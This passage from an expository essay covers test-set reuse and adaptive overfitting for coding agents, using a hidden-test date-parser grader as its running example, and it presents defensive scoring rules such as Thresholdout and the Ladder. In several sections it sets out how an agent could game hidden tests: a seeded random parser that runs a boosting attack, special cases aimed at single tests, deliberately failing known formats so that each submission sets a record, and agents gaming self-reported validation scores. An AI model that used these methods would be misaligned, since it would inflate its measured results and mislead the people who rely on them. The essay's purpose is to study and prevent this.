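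The result is much better than the 12.9 points from the general formula, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a score near 50%, where scores vary most by chance. Bertran and colleagues derive a version of the bound that uses the observed score, and for a program with no failures it reduces to the calculation above.

If each reply is the number of inputs passed, the tree branches about 201 ways at every step. The twentieth submission depends on 19 replies, so the agent could reach about 201¹⁹ programs. The same formula gives (19 ln 201 + ln 20)/200, or about 52%. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as the reply gets more detailed.

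| Reply to each of up to 20 submissions | Reachable programs | Limit on the failure rate of a program that passes all 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 3.0% |
| Whether the score beat the best so far | 2¹⁹ | 8.1% |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | about 21¹⁹ | 30% |
| Number of inputs passed | about 201¹⁹ | 52% |
| Pass or fail for each input | about 2³⁸⁰⁰ | no useful limit |

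The approximation behind these figures is poor for high failure rates. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ exactly lowers the 52% to 40%, which is still too weak to be useful. Both numbers are upper bounds on how often the parser fails, not predictions. A parser that reaches a perfect score with the help of counts may be excellent, but its score on the 200 tests is no longer enough to establish that.

A designer can shrink the tree further by limiting how many times the agent can receive a particular reply. Bertran and colleagues let an agent submit up to 50 models, told it only whether each one beat the best so far, and ended the run after the seventh improvement. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation examples, the error bound is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and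 4.7 at the seventh.

### Tests that people write by hand

All these numbers depend on the tests being independent draws from one population, which hand-written tests usually aren't. Programmers tend to pick awkward inputs on purpose, so there may be no population from which the suite is a random sample. They also write similar tests in clusters. If the 200 date strings were 20 groups of ten near-copies, and each group passed or failed as a whole, the suite would contain only 20 independent tests, and the 3% limit would rise to 30%.

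Counting transcripts remains valid for such a suite, because the theorem of Dwork and colleagues holds for any distribution of data. But the argument also needs a small failure chance for each fixed program. Hoeffding's inequality provides this when tests are drawn independently, but dependent tests would need another way to establish it. According to *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025), the vast majority of work on the subject assumes independent data, and researchers understand correlated data much less well.

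A random split recovers part of the guarantee. Suppose a team writes 400 tests by hand and picks 200 at random as the hidden tests. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without replacement from a fixed list, so it limits how far the score on the hidden tests is likely to stray from the score on all 400. It doesn't establish whether the 400 tests resemble the dates that users will type.

### The boosting attack

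The transcript bound gives a ceiling on overfitting, and Blum and Hardt showed that an attacker can get a good part of the way there. Their attack targets a contest in which participants predict *n* hidden yes-or-no labels and the grader returns the share they got right. The attacker needs no data and no model:

1. Write *k* lists of labels by tossing a fair coin for every entry.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
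3. Keep the lists that score at least 50%, and discard the rest.
4. For each label, take a majority vote among the lists that remain, and submit the result.

If 400 lists of random guesses are scored against 4,000 binary labels, each list gets half the labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. About 200 lists score above 50%. Their average score is roughly 50.6%, so each has about a 50.6% chance of being right on any given label. When these 200 lists vote on each label, the correct answer gets 101.3 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, and wins on about 57% of the labels. On new labels, the combined list would score 50%, like any other list of random guesses.

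In general, the attack raises the measured score above chance by an amount of order √(*k*/*n*). An attacker who merely picked the best of the *k* lists would gain much less. For 4,000 labels, the normal approximation gives these expected scores:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.5% | 51.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71% |

With 20 submissions, the vote scores barely higher than the best single list. Its advantage grows with more submissions because it combines the lucky matches from half of the lists, while picking a winner uses only those from one.

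Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score, and the attacker didn't need to know which ones. The reported score rose far above chance, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. Rounding the score does little to stop the attack, which tolerates errors up to 1/√*n*, or about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

The attacker can write all the random lists beforehand, so only the last submission is adaptive. That single adaptive step is enough to lose the logarithmic growth that holds for submissions fixed in advance. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) states that, in general, plain averages can be wrong by up to the order of √(*k*/*n*) once queries come in two or more rounds.

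### What the attack looks like in a program

A coding agent that can't see the hidden inputs could still run the attack. For ambiguous slash dates, the parser could compute a checksum from the string and a seed number, and put the month first whenever the result is even. Each seed then gives a random but repeatable set of answers to strings the agent has never seen. On the 12 ambiguous dates in the running example, a vote among the better seeds from 20 submissions would get about nine right, while a parser that always puts the month first would get seven. On new ambiguous dates, the vote would still be right half the time.

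No agent would write that parser by accident, but honest tuning can have a similar effect. Suppose the parser has 19 optional rules, each of which affects four of the 200 hidden inputs and makes no difference to accuracy on dates in general. The agent submits a baseline, then uses its other 19 submissions to switch one rule at a time, keeping each change that raises the score. If each input is parsed correctly under only one setting, and that setting is equally likely to be on or off, the better setting for a rule gets 2.75 of its four inputs right on average, instead of 2. Over 19 rules, this adds about 14 correct inputs, or 7 percentage points, without improving the parser on new dates.

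*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example from statistics. An analyst has *n* records with *d* attributes and wants a weighted sum of the attributes that is high on average. She asks whether each attribute's average in her records is positive or negative, then gives all the attributes equal weight with the matching sign. If the attributes are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the true average of any such sum is zero. Yet without doing anything most people would call cheating, she will see an average of about √(2*d*/(π*n*)) in her sample, which is 0.25 for 100 attributes and 1,000 records.

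An attacker also needs more queries when each test has more possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with *m* possible labels, an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels needs at least on the order of *m* times as many queries to gain the same advantage, ignoring logarithmic factors. Most programming tests have a huge number of possible outputs, so random guessing would not help an agent. The attack becomes practical when the agent has narrowed the answer down to a few candidates, such as day-first and month-first dates.

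Feldman and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. An attacker who starts from a good model can restrict each guess to the model's top two classes, which makes the problem nearly binary. Their best attack gained only about 3 percentage points from 5,000 queries.

### How many adaptive queries a test set can support

Dwork and colleagues began the systematic study of these problems, now called adaptive data analysis, in a 2014 paper. They were concerned with false discoveries in science, where researchers often choose their next analysis after seeing earlier results from the same data. Statisticians had known of special cases for decades. In 1983, David Freedman simulated an analyst who picks the variables that look significant, fits a regression to them on the same data, and finds strong relationships in pure noise.

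Dwork and colleagues study a general form of the question. An analyst asks *k* questions about an unknown population, which are answered from *n* independent samples. Each question is about the population average of some quantity between 0 and 1, and the analyst may choose it after seeing the earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues ask how large *n* must be for all the answers to be within *α* of the truth. A test score fits this form because the population score is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the program passes a test and 0 when it fails.

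The table gives the main results, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column applies these results to 10,000 tests and an error of 5 percentage points. Since the omitted factors can be large, the figures in that column are useful only for comparing the rows.

| Method of answering | Samples needed | Queries supported by 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, queries fixed in advance | (log *k*)/*α*² | tens of billions |
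| Exact scores, adaptive queries | *k*/*α*² | 25 |
| Scores with added noise, adaptive queries | √*k*/*α*² | 625 |
| Best known method, adaptive queries | √*k*/*α* + 1/*α*² | about 250,000 |

When queries are adaptive, returning exact scores takes about *k*/*α*² samples, about as many as drawing a fresh set of tests for every query. Dwork and colleagues found that adding random noise to each score reduces the number of samples needed, although it makes each score less precise. With the noise, replacing any one test would barely change the probability of each possible transcript, so the agent's later programs can't depend much on that test. Computer scientists had developed this property, called differential privacy, to protect personal records. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, improved the analysis and obtained the rate in the third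 row.

That rate stood for about a decade. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains where it comes from. Hiding *k* answers at a privacy level *ε* takes noise of about √*k*/(*nε*), where a smaller *ε* means stronger hiding. The standard argument requires *ε* to be as small as the permitted error *α*, and the noise must also stay below *α*, which together give *n* ≈ √*k*/*α*². In November 2026, Gribelyuk and colleagues proved that a different mechanism needs only √*k*/*α* + 1/*α*² samples, and they verified the result in the proof checker Lean. That number nearly matches the known lower limit, so little further improvement is possible when the population is unrestricted.

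### The hardness results

For a fixed error, the number of adaptive queries that any of these methods can answer grows at most with the square of the number of tests. Dwork and colleagues also described a method that can answer exponentially many, but its running time grows with the number of possible inputs, which is about 6 × 10¹⁹ for date strings of ten printable characters.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) shows that no method that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can use a sample of size *n* to answer slightly more than *n*³ adaptive queries accurately for every population and every analyst. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption.

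Their proof uses a fingerprinting code, a tool from digital watermarking, to construct an analyst who recovers the hidden sample from the answers. With such a code, a film distributor can mark each customer's copy so that even a pirated version mixed from several copies can be traced to at least one of those customers. In the proof, the possible data items correspond to the customers, and the sequence of answers corresponds to the pirated film. If the answers are accurate, the analyst can use them to identify one item in the hidden sample.

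Each recovery takes about *n*² queries. The analyst then leaves the recovered item out of later queries and repeats the process until only a few items remain unknown. The answers then depend on a tiny sample, and the analyst can easily find a query that the method gets wrong. Encryption hides how each query treats items outside the sample, so the method can't use this information to avoid the error.

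In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit on queries from *n*³ to about *n*². They used a code that identifies the items one after another within a single sequence of queries, instead of restarting for each item. Noisy scores can reach this limit, apart from logarithmic factors. Steinke and Ullman also proved that unlimited computing power doesn't raise this limit once each data item has about *n*² yes-or-no attributes.

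For a grader with 200 tests, *n*² is 40,000 queries. An agent with 20 submissions stays far below that, although an automated search might reach it. The theorem describes growth as *n* increases and leaves out constants, so 40,000 can't be taken as a safe limit for this grader. With exact scores, a program can begin to fit the hidden tests after far fewer queries, as the boosting attack shows.

### Worst cases and ordinary agents

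These results describe the worst that any agent could do, and an ordinary agent may do much less damage. In the hardness proofs, the analyst chooses the population. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) points out that somebody who already knew the population would have little reason to ask questions about it. The paper also proves hardness for an analyst without that advantage, but the proof relies on public-key cryptography, a stronger assumption. So the hardness doesn't depend entirely on the analyst knowing the population, but the proof still assumes an analyst who is trying to make the method fail.

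The barrier also concerns methods that give an estimate for every question. Steinke and Ullman show that it applies even when a method has to be accurate on only somewhat more than half of the questions. But a grader doesn't have to give an estimate for every submission, since it can refuse to score one or report only the best result so far. The Ladder and a related method called Thresholdout, both described in a later section, use this flexibility.

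Feldman and colleagues argue that if the √(*k*/*n*) error were typical, people would find reused test sets far less useful than they do. Blum and Hardt suggest one explanation, which is that someone who checks a score only to see whether the latest submission clearly beats the previous best in effect uses very little of the information in it.

If the agent writing the date parser used each count only to decide whether to keep its latest change, its final program would depend on 19 yes-or-no answers, and the limit on its failure rate would be 8.1% instead of 52%. But an evaluator can rely on the lower figure only if the grader withholds the count, because once a language model has read that 177 of 200 inputs passed, the number may influence its next program in ways nobody can list in advance.

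## How much overfitting repeated use has caused in practice

Measurements, mostly from 2019, found that reuse had damaged real test sets far less than in the worst case, where a heavily reused test set becomes nearly worthless. Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, which learn from examples how to sort inputs into classes, and it may not apply to code that an agent writes line by line.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

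Most Kaggle contests split the test set at random into a public part, whose score contestants see after each submission, and a private part, whose score they see only when the contest ends. Contestants can overfit to the public part but get no feedback from the private one, so the difference between the two scores estimates the overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

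The closest analysis covered the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. If overfitting had been widespread, public accuracy would have kept rising while private accuracy stalled. In 33 of the 34, the two rose together and stayed close to equal. The exception was a robot surface-detection contest, whose organizers confirmed a problem with the random split.

One speech-recognition contest received 24,263 submissions, which were scored on a public set of only 3,171 examples. Among the top 10% of submissions, public and private accuracy differed by only about one percentage point, and private accuracy tended to be higher. A worst-case error of order √(*k*/*n*) would have made the public scores meaningless. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the top public scores were about one point too high, which may be mild overfitting.

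A finer test did find more large gaps between public and private scores than chance would predict. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large the gap would be if each submission's mistakes had fallen at random into the public and private parts of the test set. Large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern overfitting would produce. But with test sets this large, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and the calculation doesn't account for the similarity between many submissions.

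Five contests had much larger average gaps. One was the robot contest, and the other four had very little independent test data. One of those four had 90 public examples, and another took its roughly 4,000 examples from the brain recordings of seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, 50 times as many as the date parser's grader holds.

These results seem to conflict with the complaints about inflated public scores that Blum and Hardt found on Kaggle's forums. Part of the explanation may be that contestants notice changes in rank, which noise alone can cause when many entries have nearly equal scores. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though both can vary considerably.

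Roelofs and colleagues concluded that their findings cast doubt on whether limits on test-set reuse make results more reliable. That seems too strong, because Kaggle already limited how often contestants could submit. The submissions also came from many teams, and apart from the leaderboard, each team saw replies only to its own work, so the data can't show what a single agent would do with all 24,263 replies.

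### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet (1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes), two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They collected new images from the original sources, repeated the original labelling procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on the resulting 10,000 ImageNet images and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images.

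| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new images, but later models tended to lose less accuracy than earlier ones. If overfitting had caused the drops, later models should have lost more, because their developers had seen more results from the old test sets. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

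Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They had asked several workers whether each image showed a given class, and then built three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets that differed in how often workers had said yes. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with the least agreement among workers, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most. The table uses the set with the least agreement, because its agreement rate was closest to the original's. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the procedure for matching agreement rates was biased, and that correcting it left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

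Overfitting could still have inflated all the old scores by the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't exclude this. However, Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, point out that scores dropped by a comparable amount for models from before ImageNet, and nobody could have fitted those models to its test images.

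### Why reuse did so little damage

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which could all be partly right.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When models agree this much, a test set that happens to be easy raises all their scores together, so trying another model adds little chance that one will come out ahead by luck.

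The measured effect of model similarity is modest, though. With 50,000 test images, the ordinary union bound keeps the test scores of 257,397 models, all chosen in advance, within one percentage point of their population scores. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. In a tree of transcripts, each one-bit reply doubles the number of possible models, so a factor of four allows only two more replies. Under a stronger assumption about how the models' mistakes overlap, the bound covers 100 million models. But an exact accuracy on 50,000 images has 50,001 possible values, so two such replies could lead to 2.5 billion different third submissions, far more than the bound covers. These bounds therefore can't explain how ImageNet withstood years of adaptive use.

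An attacker needs more queries to overfit when there are more classes. Feldman and colleagues call the size of the increase surprising, because a label with 1,000 possible values contains only about 10 bits of information. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much overfitting is possible for a given number of classes, queries and examples.

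Having many classes probably makes accidental overfitting harder, but reused test sets have stayed reliable even with few classes. Recht and colleagues found no more overfitting on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, than on ImageNet, which has 1,000. The agent experiments below also showed no visible overfitting on two yes-or-no tasks, predicting income and judging sentiment.

**Responding only to clear gains.** Blum and Hardt's explanation, covered in the previous section, was that researchers react only when a model clearly beats the previous best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports scores on several criteria. A model with a mediocre average may still be the best under some weighting of the criteria, so many more submissions count as improvements. With *k* submissions and a fixed number of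 criteria, the test-set size needed to track the best score under every weighting grows with log *k*. Once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log *k*, the required size grows with √*k*.

They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Each submission was a router that sent every question at random to one of two language models. After up to 32,768 submissions, a final router followed the majority vote of the routers that the feedback had favoured. When the grader revealed the average score only if it set a new record, the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials. This happened in 95.2% of trials when the grader revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task.

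This was a deliberate attack, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. It is still a reason to be cautious with detailed replies. If the date parser's grader gave separate scores for slash dates, two-digit years and misspelt months, an agent would have several chances to see a clear gain, even if its overall score stayed flat.

**Short descriptions.** Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who knows everything known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. They ask how many bits this expert would need to reproduce a model. At most 2*ᵏ* models have a description of *k* bits, and the test set did not influence how the expert interprets those descriptions, so the union bound applies as it did for transcripts.

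The expert would understand "train with momentum 0.9", a standard technique from before ImageNet, but would need a full explanation of "use Batch Normalization", which came later and may have become popular by doing well on ImageNet. Counted this way, a network called ResNet-152 takes 426 bits to describe. Its top five guesses missed the correct class on 4.49% of the 50,000 test images, and the upper bound on its population error rate is 7.39%. With less generous assumptions about the length of English text and what the expert knows, the description grows to 1,032 bits and the bound rises to 9.49%, which is still informative.

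I find this the most convincing of the four

 explanations, because it covers adaptive use and gives limits tight enough to mean something. Its weak point is that somebody has to judge what an imaginary expert would understand.

### Squeezing an agent's strategy into 32 tokens

A language-model agent can stand in for the expert, because a fresh copy remembers nothing of an earlier run. Bertran and colleagues used this to test the short-description explanation on eight machine-learning tasks:

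1. An "explorer" agent trained models for up to several hundred rounds and received a validation score for each.
2. A second agent read the explorer's records and summarized its strategy in at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models read.
3. A "reproducer" agent received the summary and the training data, but not the explorer's code or any access to the validation data.

The researchers repeated the last two steps at each of the 41 checkpoints where an explorer had set a new best score. At 38 of them, the reproducer's validation score was better than the explorer's or at most 5% worse. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Reproducers given a blank summary did only about as well as the explorer's first model, so the later gains came from the summaries. One explorer built a language model with about 30 non-default settings, and a 16-token summary was enough to reproduce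 its performance, though an eight-token summary was not.

The 5% margin is wide enough that it could hide a small amount of overfitting. For a classifier with 94% accuracy, it allows a difference of 4.7 points. The explorers' scores on a separate holdout are more direct evidence, and they stayed close to the validation scores on all eight tasks. Explorers also did as well with one-bit replies, in an experiment the next section describes.

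The validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples for the tasks scored by example. Even so, the formal bound on the error is weak. For a 32-token summary and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it is about 20 percentage points with 5,000 examples and 98 with 200. Bertran and colleagues note that the bound is loose because it counts every possible string of tokens, while real summaries use only a small fraction of them.

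They also checked whether the method fails when an agent has overfitted. In this stress test, they gave explorers the validation examples with their labels and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images, or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers, now with summaries of up to 128 tokens, scored more than 5% below the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints. They also did so at six of the other 64, and those six were false alarms.

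The stress test involved large-scale disclosure, so it provides little evidence about smaller gains from selection. In the running example, "put the month first" raises the date parser's measured score by a point through luck alone. A summary could easily include those four words, and a reproducer would then get the same lucky point.

### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

Agents show a clearer gap on MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle contests. An agent uses a validation score to search for a solution, and the benchmark awards medals based on a hidden test set. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of contests with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

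That figure probably overstates the harm from overfitting. Some of the extra medals gained by choosing on test score would come from luck on the test set. Medals also depend on a cutoff, so a tiny difference in score can decide whether one is awarded.

*AIRA_2* names two causes of the gap. Agents can game their self-reported validation scores, and they use the same validation data both to guide the search and to pick the final solution. In Bertran and colleagues' main experiment, a separate program computed the scores on data the agents couldn't open. This rules out the first cause and may explain why the gaps there were smaller. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), the gap can also misdirect the search. If an agent builds on a candidate that scored well by luck, it may spend its remaining time improving the wrong solution.

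### Programs that branch on a single test

The studies above measured models that learn from training data. A developer who reacts to a test score can change the learning rate or the number of layers, but such a change affects predictions on many images, so it would be hard to correct one test image without affecting others. In ordinary code, an `if` statement can change the result for one test case and leave the rest alone. A later section describes programs for graphics chips that branch on the settings used in their tests.

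The explanations for harmless reuse therefore give less reassurance about programs, especially when the grader returns error messages:

- A date parser with one added special case is almost identical to the version before it. Twenty such additions can still raise its measured score by 10 points, so similarity between versions doesn't prevent overfitting.
- A huge number of possible answers protects against guessing, but not against an assertion message that gives the answer.
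- An agent might dismiss the gain from one special case as noise, but several together look like a clear improvement.
- A long table of special cases wouldn't fit into 32 tokens, but one or two might.

How much one or two special cases matter depends on the number of tests and the scoring rule. Two are worth one percentage point with 200 inputs, but would be worth 20 with ten. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single special case can turn a failed task into a solved one. Such near misses can be common, as they were in Zero2Repo.

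## Scoring rules that let a test set be reused

A grader can follow a fixed rule about when to reply and how precisely, so that the agent learns little about the hidden tests even after many submissions. Researchers have proposed several such rules since 2015, mostly for prediction contests. The rules assume that the grader returns only scores or verdicts. If it also forwards tracebacks, the agent can read test content in them even if the rule limits what the scores reveal.

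### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for an analyst who has a training set and wants to check results on a holdout. For a coding agent, the public tests can serve as the training set. The grader runs each submission on the public and hidden tests and compares the two scores. If they are close, it returns the public score, which the agent could have computed alone. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden score plus random noise and deducts from the agent's budget.

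```
limit = T + noise
for each submission:
    if budget is 0: stop replying
    if |hidden score - public score| > limit + fresh noise:
        budget = budget - 1
        limit = T + fresh noise
        reply with hidden score + fresh noise
    else:
        reply with public score
```

Suppose the date parser has 200 public tests, drawn the same way as the 200 hidden ones, and the threshold *T* is 5 percentage points. The first version passes 92% of the public tests and 90% of the hidden ones, so the grader returns "92%". The agent learns only that its hidden score is within about 5 points of 92%. It then adds special cases for 12 public strings, which raises the public score to 98% but leaves the hidden score at 90%. The gap is now 8 points, so the grader returns about 91.2% and deducts one unit from the budget.

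The agent therefore gets a new number from the hidden tests mainly when its public score is no longer accurate. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every reply is within a chosen error *τ* of the population score until the budget *B* runs out. The number of hidden tests required grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions and roughly with the square root of *B*. With *n* hidden tests, an agent could make exponentially many submissions in *n*, as long as fewer than about *n*² of them overfit the public tests.

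The constants in the proof are far too large for a real test suite. For 20 submissions, a budget of one, an error of 10 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.1 million hidden tests. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these values for direct use, and their own experiment used weaker settings.

In that experiment, a simulated analyst had 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 attributes and a random yes-or-no label. No classifier could therefore be right more than half the time on new records. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, took the 500 with the strongest training correlation, and gave each an equal vote. With an ordinary holdout, the resulting classifier appeared over 63% accurate on both sets. When the analyst made the same checks through Thresholdout, with a threshold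 of 4 points and noise of about 1 point, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout. In a second version, 20 attributes carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

Thresholdout suits coding agents less well, because it relies on public and hidden scores that normally agree. An agent that can run the public tests will usually keep working until it passes all of them. If its hidden score is 85%, the gap is 15 points on every submission, and the budget soon runs out. Hand-written public tests may also be easier than the hidden ones, which produces a gap without any overfitting.

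The proof allows a way around this, because the estimate that the grader checks doesn't have to come from a training set. The agent could forecast its own hidden score, and the grader would confirm or correct the forecast. An agent with accurate forecasts would use little of its budget, but agents judge their own code poorly, as the first section reported.

### The Ladder

A contest leaderboard needs less than Thresholdout provides, since it only has to show the best result so far. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this narrower task, and Hardt (2015) reports in *The reusable holdout* that it is more accurate than Thresholdout for that purpose. The grader stores the best score it has released and releases a new one only if a submission beats that score by more than a set margin.

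```
best = none
for each submission:
    score = share of hidden tests passed
    if best is none or score > best + step:
        best = score, rounded to the nearest multiple of step
    reply with best
```

With a step of 5 points, a run on the date parser might look like this:

| Submission | Hidden score | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard formats only | 73.0% | 75% |
| 2. Adds abbreviated months | 79.0% | 75% |
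| 3. Adds two-digit years, refuses ambiguous dates | 85.0% | 85% |
| 4. Reads ambiguous dates month first | 88.5% | 85% |
| 5. Reads ambiguous dates day first | 87.5% | 85% |
| 6. Month first again, adds misspelt months | 91.0% | 90% |

The agent can't tell from submissions 4 and 5 which date order suits the hidden tests better, so it can't gain the lucky point described in the first section. But it also gets no credit for submission 2, which was 6 points better than the first, because the grader had rounded the first score up from 73 to 75 and required the new score to exceed 80.

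The step can also keep the agent from learning that it has passed every test. Once the grader has reported 95%, a submission would need to score more than 100% to change the reply. A designer who uses all-or-nothing grading would have to add a separate message for a perfect score.

Blum and Hardt measure the Ladder by its leaderboard error, which is the largest difference, at any point in the run, between the reported best score and the highest population score among the submissions so far. The Ladder avoids the hardness results for adaptive queries because it doesn't have to estimate how good the other submissions are.

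The size of the error follows from counting transcripts. With a step of *η*, the grader can announce at most about 1/*η* improvements. For *k* submissions and *n* tests, somebody who wanted to write down when each one came and what it said would need on the order of log(*kn*)/*η* bits. The transcript bound then allows an overfitting error of order √(log(*kn*)/(*ηn*)), and the step adds an error of up to *η*. A small step makes the first error large, and a large step makes the second one large. The total is lowest when they are about equal, which happens at

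*η* ≈ (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

The leaderboard error is of the same order. It shrinks as *n*^(−1/3), where *n* is the number of tests, so halving it takes eight times as many tests. It depends on the number of submissions, *k*, only through its logarithm. By contrast, an attacker who sees exact scores can create an error that grows as √*k*. Blum and Hardt also prove that no scoring rule can get the error below order √(log *k*/*n*), even when the submissions are fixed in advance.

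For the date parser, a step of 5 points leaves 21 possible values, and the reported best never falls, so there are about 69 billion possible transcripts after 19 replies. If the grader instead reported every score, rounded to the nearest 5 points, there would be about 10²⁵. With the smaller number, a program that passes all 200 tests after 20 submissions has a failure rate below 14%, with 95% confidence. The limits in the earlier table were 30% for rounding alone and 8.1% for a single bit per submission.

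**Choosing the step automatically.** A fixed step that works early in a contest may be too coarse later, when submissions are better and more alike. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a parameter-free version. It computes the standard deviation *s* of the test-by-test differences between the new submission's results and the previous best's, and reports the new score if the gain exceeds *s*/√*n*.

The rule is simpler for tests that a program either passes or fails. The net gain is the number of tests the new version fixes minus the number it breaks. The grader reports the new score if the square of the net gain is larger than the number of tests whose result changed. Switching the date parser from day first to month first fixes seven tests and breaks five, so the net gain is 2. Its square, 4, is smaller than the 12 results that changed, so the grader does not report the new score. A version with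 two new special cases fixes two tests and breaks none. The square is again 4, but only two results changed, so the grader reports the new score.

The parameter-free rule is therefore good at filtering out changes that reshuffle many results, as retraining a classifier tends to do, but much weaker against code that targets individual tests. Blum and Hardt describe it as mainly heuristic. It resembles a significance test at roughly the 0.15 level, but the usual theory of significance testing assumes that the submission doesn't depend on the tests used to grade it, and the rule doesn't correct for being applied many times.

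Blum and Hardt ran the boosting attack against the parameter-free Ladder, with scores computed from 4,000 labels. They strengthened the attack by letting it vote only among the random lists that had set a new record score. Even so, the error in the final score was no larger than expected from picking the highest-scoring random list. Each record makes the next one harder to set, so *k* random lists produce only about log *k* records, which leaves the attacker few lists to combine.

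They also applied the rule to a finished Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, where 200 teams had made 1,785 usable submissions and 3,600 examples had determined the public ranking. The Ladder's scores swapped the sixth and eighth entries in the private top ten and changed the order of the fifth to seventh entries in the public one. These differences are smaller than the contest could measure. On the private data, Kaggle's top public entry differed significantly from only two of the next nine after a correction for multiple comparisons.

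This is evidence that the Ladder wouldn't have spoiled a sound ranking. It is little evidence of whether the Ladder would have corrected a ranking distorted by overfitting, since hardly any overfitting had occurred in the contest. The teams had also worked with Kaggle's ordinary scores, so nobody knows how they would have fared with less feedback.

The simplest way to run a contest is to give every team its own Ladder, but a team with several accounts can then collect several sets of replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that keeping the error within *ε* across *M* accounts takes about *M*/*ε*³ tests, ignoring logarithmic factors, so ten accounts would need about ten times as many tests as one. Parallel copies of a coding agent that share notes are in the same position as a team with many accounts. A designer could make all the copies share one Ladder.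 Blum and Hardt suggest something similar for contests, with one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team.

### A Ladder with noise

When the Ladder announces a score, it is close to the measured one, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The ordinary boosting attack stalls because random answers soon stop setting records. An attacker who is certain of some of the answers can avoid this by getting them wrong at first and then correcting a few more with each submission, so that every submission sets a record however the random answers score.

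A coding agent could do this with the date parser. It would deliberately fail on date formats such as "2024-03-03", then restore a few of them with each submission while also trying a new random rule for ambiguous dates. The parameter-free Ladder would report an exact score every time. If the agent knew how many tests used the restored formats, it could work out how well each random rule had done and combine the better ones at the end.

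Hardt uses this attack to prove a limit on a class of rules he calls faithful. When a faithful rule reports an improvement, the score it reports is likely to be very close to the measured score. No faithful rule's error can shrink faster than *n*^(−1/3), and both versions of the Ladder are faithful.

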